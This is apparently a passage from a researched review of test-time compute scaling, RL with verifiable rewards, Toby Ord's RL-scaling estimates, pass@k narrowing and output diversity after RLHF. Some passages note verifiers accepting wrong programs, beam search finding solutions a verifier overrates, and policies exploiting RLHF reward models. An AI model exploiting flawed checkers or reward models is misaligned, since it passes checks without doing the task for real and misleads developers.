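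Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. They accepted programs that passed each benchmark's original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to decide whether those programs were correct. In one exercise, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also rounded them down to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

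Weaker models produced such false positives more often. Several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. An evaluation could not have detected this if it used the original tests both to choose and to grade answers, as Brown and colleagues' evaluation on SWE-bench Lite did.

When problems vary in difficulty, later attempts are also riskier than earlier ones. The model soon solves the easy problems, so most of the remaining attempts go to hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval with a simplified model in which 58% of problems are easy (87% success per attempt), the rest are hard (13%), and the checker accepts a quarter of wrong answers. Those figures give the following results:

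| Attempt | Right answers added | Wrong answers added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| All later ones | 4.4% | 7.3% |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. If it does ten times as much harm, the developer shouldn't use the model at all. In the experiments, when a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested. When wrong answers did less harm, some models, such as Code Llama, benefited from many more attempts.

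The ceiling on gains from drawing more answers depends on the checker. Much of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, and a proof checker imposes no such ceiling because it doesn't accept invalid proofs. The argument also assumes that the developer returns the first answer that passes. Collecting many passing programs and comparing their behaviour on new inputs could expose some of the wrong ones, but Stroebl and colleagues did not test this.

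### When search beats a larger model

A developer with a fixed budget can either search with a small model or train a larger one. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared the two on MATH, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and a learned verifier that scored each step of a solution. They sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them.

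The best search method depended on the question's difficulty. On easy questions, beam search over solution steps got worse with more computation, because it found repetitive or very short solutions that the verifier overrated. On harder questions, it consistently beat best-of-n. On the hardest fifth, no method made much progress. Picking the best method for each difficulty level roughly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, such as 16 samples instead of 64. But Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per question to measure difficulty and left that computation out of the comparison.

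To compare search with a larger model, they had to account for how heavily people would use it. Making a model M times larger multiplies the cost of both pretraining and every answer by M. A developer who keeps the small model can spend the savings on answers, which multiplies the computation available for each one by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on. The 3 is there because training on a token costs about three times as much as generating one. For a model 14 times larger, the small model gets about 258 times its usual computation per answer when R is 0.16, but only 16 times when R is 22.

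Search with the small model generally did better on easy and medium questions or when R was low, while the larger model generally did better on the hardest questions or when R was high. The larger model gave only one answer per question, so the comparison shows how best to use a fixed amount of compute. It doesn't show that larger models benefit less from search.

Later work found larger advantages for small models in some cases. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1B model with a well-chosen search method beat a 405B model on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. The best method again depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the question. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) also found no single best method across eight open models of 7B to 235B parameters. With the best method for each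 type of model, accuracy kept rising as test-time compute increased.

### Does verification scale better than imitation?

Developers can also teach a model to use long answers well without a verifier, by having it imitate successful solutions. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that this approach falls further behind methods that use verification or RL as test-time compute budgets grow.

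One theoretical analysis compares training on n expert solutions with training on n of the model's own solutions marked right or wrong. The model may write up to H tokens, and its reward is higher the sooner it reaches the right answer. In the worst case, imitating the expert solutions falls short of the best expert by at least about H/√n, while a simple method that trains a verifier falls short by at most about H/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. If n grows in proportion to H, the shortfall from imitation grows as √H, while the shortfall with a verifier stays constant.

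The proof needs two conditions. The model's solutions to a problem must vary a lot in how quickly they succeed, which makes them hard to imitate. The model must also have a reasonable chance of producing a solution clearly better than its own average, which the verifier can then select. Setlur and colleagues found that both conditions held for Llama models on MATH, where best-of-n with a trained verifier matched imitation while using about an eighth of the computation per answer. But imitation was 2.1 points more accurate on the problems whose solutions varied least.

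This result is compatible with the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found, because they kept the checker fixed, whereas Setlur and colleagues let the verifier's training data grow with the token budget. When Setlur and colleagues held that data fixed in a small experiment, reinforcement learning against the verifier nearly matched the expert until the budget became large, then fell slightly behind, probably because the verifier had become less accurate on longer answers.

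## From o1 to 2026: returns to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

A checker can also supply the reward for training. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1's performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. Since then, the dispute has been about what further gains of this kind cost and whether developers can afford many more.

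### How checking the answer teaches long reasoning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems and a program marks each attempt. In a typical setup, described in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), an 8B model writes up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and then a solution. Software strips out the reasoning, compares the final answer with the correct one, and gives a reward of +1 if they match and −1 if they don't.

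The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. Many developers start from GRPO, the algorithm used in the GLM experiments, which calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the problem's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87. Training then raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts, including the reasoning, and does so more strongly when successes are rare. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

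A policy usually has much less to exploit in a checker than in RLHF's predictions of human preference. Khatri and colleagues left out the KL penalty and trained for far longer than the ByteDance RLHF runs that peaked and then declined.

The reward doesn't specify how to reason, but it applies to the whole attempt that produced an answer. Any habit that tends to lead to right answers therefore becomes more common, such as checking a step or abandoning a dead end. Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with o1's researchers describes backtracking and self-correction as abilities that emerged when the model had more time to think. *o1 a technical primer* calls this implicit search, in which the model explores alternatives inside one long text without a separate program, such as beam search, to manage them.

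Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models to reason entirely in chess moves, which let the researchers rebuild each chain of thought as a tree of possible continuations. During reinforcement learning, the trees grew wider but hardly any deeper. The models proposed better moves, considered the correct move more often, and more often committed to the best candidate they had found. They still struggled to find lines of more than five moves.

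### Ord's estimate of what RL compute buys

In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that gains from this kind of training would soon require very large amounts of compute. His main evidence was a pair of graphs from the o1 announcement. Both plot accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other for the compute used to answer.

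Over the roughly hundredfold range of compute on each graph, extra inference raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while extra RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more inference compute or 10,000 times more RL compute. At that rate, ten times more RL compute improves accuracy about as much as three times more inference compute.

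He checked this against later models. OpenAI's training curve for o1 and its successor o3 shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1. As the exchange rate predicts, o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens.

Low returns were tolerable while RL was a tiny part of the training bill. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. The arithmetic changes as RL catches up:

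| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute after a tenfold increase in RL |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times as much |

A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached the third row. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He expected perhaps another jump or two from scaling RL 10 or 100 times further, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

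Ord estimated how much RL it would take to match one GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each generation used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier analyses, one of them on board games, suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times more inference. To convert this to RL, Ord doubled the number of factors of ten from three to six, which gives a million times more RL. He calculated that, starting from Grok 4, this would take five new data centres as large as the existing one for every GPU it contains, and five years of the world's electricity.

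That would leave inference, with its cost for every question, as the main way to turn more compute into better answers.

### How firm is the exchange rate?

OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the original graphs, so Ord had to infer the hundredfold range, which a later version with labels confirmed. The slopes still come from a few points read off a chart. Taken literally, a rise from 33% to 66% for each hundredfold increase in RL compute implies that a 60-point gain would require about 4,300 times more, while the o1-to-o3 curve gives about 7,400. The rule that ten times more RL compute matches about three times more inference compute is less sensitive to the choice of slope, since all of these readings equate a tenfold increase in RL with 3.2 to 3.5 times more inference.

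As far as Ord knew, OpenAI had published training curves only for competition mathematics. He found that GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on a science test and a software test, which would fit the rule if OpenAI had used ten times as much RL to train GPT-5 as o3. But the tenfold figure is a guess, so the comparison can't confirm the rule.

The millionfold estimate is much weaker because errors in its steps multiply. If matching a GPT generation took 300 times more inference instead of 1,000 times, the required increase in RL would fall from a millionfold to 90,000-fold. A company whose RL already costs as much as its pretraining still couldn't afford that, so Ord's practical conclusion holds despite a fairly large error, provided the slope stays the same.

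RL's disadvantage relative to inference may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that better algorithms make RL more efficient, and that the method Khatri and colleagues developed had more than twice the slope of standard GRPO on comparable tests. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold increase in RL compute to 100-fold, which would erase the disadvantage. The experiments show that the slope can change a lot, but they used far less compute than o1 or o3 and don't establish the slope for the largest models.

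Ord also suggested that the returns are poor because RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does. A commenter on the original post, *How well does RL scale?*, pointed out that this does not explain the lower slope. A constant difference in efficiency shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. For the slope to be lower, RL's efficiency must fall faster during training than pretraining's does.

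### Does RL raise the level at which inference stops helping?

In the main reply to Ord, a commenter accepts his slopes but questions the comparison. The commenter argues that adding inference improves results more than adding RL only while extra inference still helps, and that every model eventually reaches a plateau, which RL raises. The commenter asked whether Grok 4 before its RL training could match the finished model if it had 100 times more inference. Ord's conversion rate between RL and inference seems to imply that it could, but the commenter doubted it.

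Later evidence supports the reply. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that new models seem to reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. Epoch AI agrees that RL makes new tasks possible. Repeated attempts by a fixed model can also add very little. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved.

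Ord agreed and said this was part of his argument. When he compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, with its probable base model, RL gave a modest gain for answers of equal length. The larger gain came from letting the model reason for about 30 times as long, which RL had made useful. A developer therefore pays for both the RL training and the longer answers. He estimated that a typical subscriber spends about a dollar a day, and that few would pay $1,000 a day for a model that used 1,000 times as much inference. The commenter expected businesses to pay much more for a model that could do longer and more valuable tasks.

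Two further points weaken the worry about cost. First, Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, scoring 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. At Epoch AI's rates, the cost of using a thousand times more inference would fall back to the original level in three to four and a half years. Second, costs also rise because models take on bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on a given task relative to what a person would charge for it. Only that extra spending makes AI less competitive with human work.

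So Ord was probably right that much of RL's benefit comes through longer reasoning. But his exchange rate can't measure the gain on tasks the earlier model would never have solved, and solving those tasks is the main reason to train a new model.

### Fitted ceilings

Ord supposed that his straight lines were the middle of longer S-shaped curves. Khatri and colleagues fitted such a curve directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. If C is the compute spent on RL and R the share of attempts that are correct on held-out problems, then

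R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R_0 is the starting level, and A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which a run reaches half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the full recipe, called ScaleRL, B was about 2. At that value, a run reaches 20% of its gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

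The largest ScaleRL run trained an 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely and put the ceiling at 64.5%. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%, so the estimate depends on the choice of curve. Three smaller runs gave ceilings within 1.5 points of their average, so the researchers treat differences below about 2 points as noise.

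Several popular recipes had lower ceilings than ScaleRL's 61% in a smaller comparison. These choices moved the ceiling most:

| Change | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| A different loss function from the widely used DAPO | Much higher ceiling |
| Longer answers in training, up to 32,000 tokens from 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
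| More problems in each batch | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout | Much higher ceiling, and it passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute |

The arithmetic matters because separate programs generate the answers and update the weights, and small differences between the probabilities they compute can distort the training. Other choices, including how the developers scaled the advantages and kept their GPUs busy, mostly changed the speed of progress. A method that is ahead early can therefore fall behind in a long run.

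But few of these effects can be attributed to a single component. When the researchers removed one improvement at a time from the finished recipe, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Higher-precision arithmetic made little difference to the finished recipe on the 8B model, though it still helped Scout.

A fitted ceiling applies only to one model, one training recipe and one set of problems. In these experiments, more compute meant more passes through the same 53,000 or so mathematics problems. New problems or a better base model might have raised the ceiling. This may help explain why the curves look so unlike Ord's. If o1's accuracy could run from 0 to 100%, a rise from 20% to 80% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute would correspond to a B of only 0.3. At a B of 2, going from 20% to 80% of the eventual gain takes four times more compute, and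 the curve then flattens as it nears the ceiling. OpenAI's longer curve spans two models, and probably changes in data and methods that kept raising the ceiling.

Most training budgets are also too small to reveal a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that performance usually plateaus only late in training. Before then, a straight line fits performance against the logarithm of compute well. In mathematics, the line predicted results reliably up to about twice the compute used to fit it, but its predictions were less consistent for coding and planning.

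### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

Ord asked what happens when a developer scales RL on its own. A developer with more compute can also improve the base model first, and Shen and colleagues used their chess models to work out how to split the money. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on example reasoning, and applied RL with chess puzzles, where the reward was 1 only if every move in the solution was correct. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they derived a joint law for accuracy on the harder puzzles:

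R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log C_RL − log C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the base model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the accuracy at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C_RL.

Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and when RL compute was high, the ranking by loss matched the ranking by final score almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. The slope Ord read from OpenAI's graphs may therefore depend on the base model of the time, and a better base model could improve more from each unit of RL.

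The best share of compute for RL grew with the total compute budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. When the researchers also used the law to choose the model size, the share rose more slowly, from about 20% with a 50-million-parameter model to 28% with a 680-million-parameter one. Starting RL early on a weak base model wasted compute, but further pretraining helped less at larger budgets, so it was better to use a larger share for RL.

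These shares are well below the half that xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4. The two don't necessarily conflict, because the calculated budgets end at 10^21 operations and the largest language models use around 100,000 times more. Shen and colleagues tested the law outside chess with a 1B model trained on mathematical text. Checkpoints with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster, but the test did not measure the best split between pretraining and RL. The law's straight line describes only the part of training before gains level off, so it does not include a ceiling. The law also covers only accuracy on a single attempt. RL raised the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts much less, which bears on whether RL adds abilities that the base model lacks.

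### What had happened by late 2026

Ord expected increases in compute to contribute less to AI progress and thought progress would probably slow, though he called this a secondary claim. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* had forecast that growth in RL compute would slow to about fourfold a year, and that progress in reasoning models might slow with it.

Progress did not slow on the hardest mathematics benchmark of the time. Tier 4 of FrontierMath consists of research-level problems that can take experts weeks. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* then reported a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement rounds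 to 98%.

The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI revised it in June 2026, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4, two of them public, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. A score of 97.6% matches solving 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems. That access didn't visibly help GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI had never seen.

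At the slope Ord measured on AIME, a rise of more than 90 points would take over a million times more RL compute, or about 1,000 times more inference. RL compute can't have grown that much in 14 months. Better methods must account for much of the gain, although Tier 4 may have a steeper slope than AIME, and the record-setting models probably used more inference than their predecessors.

Anthropic's experience supports this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The forum user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* a clarification that this total includes RL, though a reply noted that the largest models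 could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Ord's figure for pretraining in the o3 period was about 10^25, so many of the later models used less than ten times as much compute in total. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but that is partly a separate matter, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

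Ord's forecast about compute has therefore held up better than his expectation about progress. Nobody has scaled RL another millionfold, and developers found other ways to improve their models. RL may still account for much of the progress. The blogger nostalgebraist observed in November 2026 that progress on an index combining many benchmarks became roughly twice as fast when OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor about a year later. On this reading, each company got one lasting acceleration when it adopted large-scale RL. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with research, and the timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

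Results in mathematics may also overstate the returns, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software engineering index, 164 to 167.

### Gains that continue past the training budget

The argument between Ord and his critics depended on where additional inference stops helping. In November 2026, James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* proposed a way to locate that point relative to training. A model that learned to reason with at most 100,000 tokens per problem may be unable to use more, so a budget of a million tokens would bring no improvement. Or it may keep improving at a million tokens and beyond, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

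One unusually long training problem shouldn't change the classification, so he defines the training budget N by where the bulk of the compute went. At least 99% of all training compute goes to problems that individually use no more than N. Extrapolation then has two measures. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares gains beyond N with those that the earlier trend f would predict:

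actual performance at C = f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)]

If a model scores 50% at N and the trend predicts 70% at ten times N, an actual score of 60% gives a slope of 0.5, because the model made half the predicted gain. A slope of zero means the model did not improve beyond its training budget.

Tillman thinks o1 and DeepSeek's R1 involved almost no extrapolation, and that developers began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects extrapolation to work best where partial progress is easy to recognize, as in mathematics or hacking. Outsiders can't measure it directly, because companies don't publish how much compute they used on each training problem.

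The distinction changes Ord's accounting. Without extrapolation, a developer who wants models to benefit from ten times more thinking has to train them on problems that take ten times more thinking, so RL and inference costs rise together. With extrapolation, the user can buy further gains at a higher price per question without the developer first spending more on RL.

Tillman expects extrapolation to improve partly through better handling of long tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests how much this can matter. On unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 with software that preserved its reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. The model's weights were the same in both runs, but the test doesn't show whether either run went beyond the training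 budget.

Extrapolation also makes a single benchmark score harder to interpret. METR argues that a score at a fixed expenditure is a poor measure if returns continue at high spending, and suggests also reporting the marginal return. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems $300 for each of 68 unsolved problems from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and a larger budget could raise that score.

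## Does training narrow what sampling can find?

Drawing more answers helps only if the later ones differ from the earlier ones. Reinforcement learning makes successful approaches more common, so it may improve a model's first attempt but reduce how much the next hundred add. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after RL with verifiable rewards. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the original models solved more when given hundreds.

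### The crossover

The mathematics experiments compared the base versions of Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that another group had trained with GRPO on problems from GSM8K and MATH. Each model produced between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks. The base models overtook the trained versions on all six, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and visual mathematics problems.

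They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

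On new problems, the first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised single-attempt accuracy by another 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

An invented example with two problems shows how both changes can happen at once. The base model solves problem A 40% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and B 0.05% of the time. The table gives the average pass@k over the two problems.

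| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21% | 48% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 52% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 56% |

The trained model does better with up to four attempts and worse with five or more. Training does little to improve the model on B because the model rarely solves it. With eight attempts per problem, as in the run above, all eight fail on B 85% of the time, and those attempts give GRPO no training signal. The updates for A also change weights that the model uses for B.

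### Does RL only sharpen what is already there?

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had taught these models no new ways to reason. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23, and the RL-trained model missed four of those but solved one that the base model had missed. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a 7B model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k tested.

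Whether a solution was "already there" before training is a matter of degree, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text. If training raised the chance of a solution from one in a million to one in ten, it would only be reweighting existing possibilities, but the user would gain a new ability. The experiments therefore measure which solutions a model can find in a few hundred attempts.

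Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models seldom solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The samples are small, but guessing doesn't seem to have favoured the base model. Guessing also can't explain the crossover in programming, where a solution has to pass tests.

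Another objection is that the training runs were too short. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) summarizes ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, as finding that longer training expands the set of problems a model can solve and keeps the trained model ahead of the base model. Length alone is unlikely to explain this opposite result, since pass@256 kept falling as the 7B run above went on. The choice of training problems or the details of the method probably matter too.

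### New solutions hidden by larger losses

An experiment from June 2026 partly reconciles the two views. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training problems. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, including some from a benchmark unlike the training set. But a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the model could solve fewer overall.

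Some of the new solutions may be due to chance. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. The researchers' other test provides stronger evidence. They updated the model only on problems where all eight training attempts had failed, using a method that makes the failed solutions less probable. On two harder benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Training only on problems with higher success rates tended to lower pass@256.

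Their explanation starts from how much pass@k gains when a problem's success rate p rises slightly:

k · (1 − p)^(k−1)

With 256 attempts, raising the success rate per attempt from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts the chance of at least one success from 23% to 40%. If the rate is already one in eight, raising it further adds almost nothing. Yet by the end of training, 64% of the weight was on problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts. Updates on those problems can't improve pass@256, but they keep concentrating probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average pass@1 on the two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

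A fall in pass@256 therefore shows that standard training can make a model lose more solutions than it gains, but it doesn't prove that RL taught the model nothing new. These experiments used one 7B model and one training set, and the 2025 study tested models only up to 32B, so the results don't establish how far training has the same effect on frontier models in late 2026.

### Variety in open-ended text

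Training on human preferences can also reduce variety. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) took a 7B LLaMA model trained to summarize Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, before and after RLHF. They measured variety in three ways: the number of distinct word sequences, how much the summaries differed in meaning as scored by a sentence-comparison model, and how often they contradicted one another. RLHF substantially lowered the first two measures but made no clear difference to the third.

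In return, the RLHF model did better on unfamiliar inputs. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its answers to the SFT model's on both the kind of task used in training and other kinds. The RLHF model's advantage grew most on instructions with several steps, which differed most from the training data. On summarization, the RLHF model was better overall, but its performance fell about as much as the SFT model's when the task changed from Reddit posts to news articles.

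A stronger KL penalty, which should keep the policy close to the more varied SFT model, lowered both quality and variety. Yue and colleagues similarly found in mathematics that a small penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

Later work differs on which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found large losses at both stages of training Tulu 3, an open 70B model. They asked it to continue poems and scored the variety of the results from 0 to 100%. The base model scored 45.4%, the SFT model 20.8% and the DPO model 10.8%.

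### How alike are the answers of different models?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared answers from the same model and from different models. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They turned every answer into a vector representing its meaning and measured the cosine similarity of pairs, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. For a single model, the average similarity among answers to one request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

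The 0.1 to 0.2 similarity typical of answers to unrelated requests is a weak baseline for judging how extreme these figures are, because answers to the same request can be very similar even when they express different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured such pairs and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is still about two to three times as high.

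Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. The models in the original study overwhelmingly compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it, and the river appeared in 90% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues labelled. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so it may be the most common human answer too.

### How preference data can favour the typical answer

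If people slightly prefer familiar wording, RLHF can turn that preference into a large loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is the model before preference training, and α is the strength of the bias. Their formula also includes a noise term, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of the result. Putting this reward into the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives

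π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · e^(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor matters. Suppose the original model compares time to a river 60% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 10%. With γ = 2, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. With γ = 5, they become 97%, 3% and 0.01%. Even a weak bias can have this effect if the KL penalty is also weak. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, an α of 0.2 gives γ = 5. Karan and Du deliberately used the same kind of sharpening to improve mathematical reasoning, but here it makes some equally useful answers much rarer.

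The researchers looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure probability. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so they support the direction of the effect but can't be used directly to calculate γ.

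The bias is unlikely to be the only cause, since SFT reduced variety in Tulu 3 before any preference training. Errors in the reward model can also reduce variety by giving equally good answers different scores. If two such answers receive scores 0.1 apart and β is 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by 7.4. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models agreed less well with human ratings when answers were of similar quality, which is when these errors reduce variety most.

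### What Verbalized Sampling recovered

A different prompt can recover some of the lost variety. Verbalized Sampling prompts the model for, say, five answers and the probability of each, instead of one answer. When Zhang and colleagues requested stories beginning "Without a goodbye", three responses to an ordinary prompt all described a woman named Elara vanishing from her partner's home. The Verbalized Sampling prompt produced stories about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing in a club.

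Across creative writing tasks, the method increased measured variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. On Tulu 3 after DPO, it kept 66.8% of the base model's variety, while ordinary prompting kept 23.8%. Training had therefore not removed this variety from the weights, but repeating the same prompt rarely produced it.

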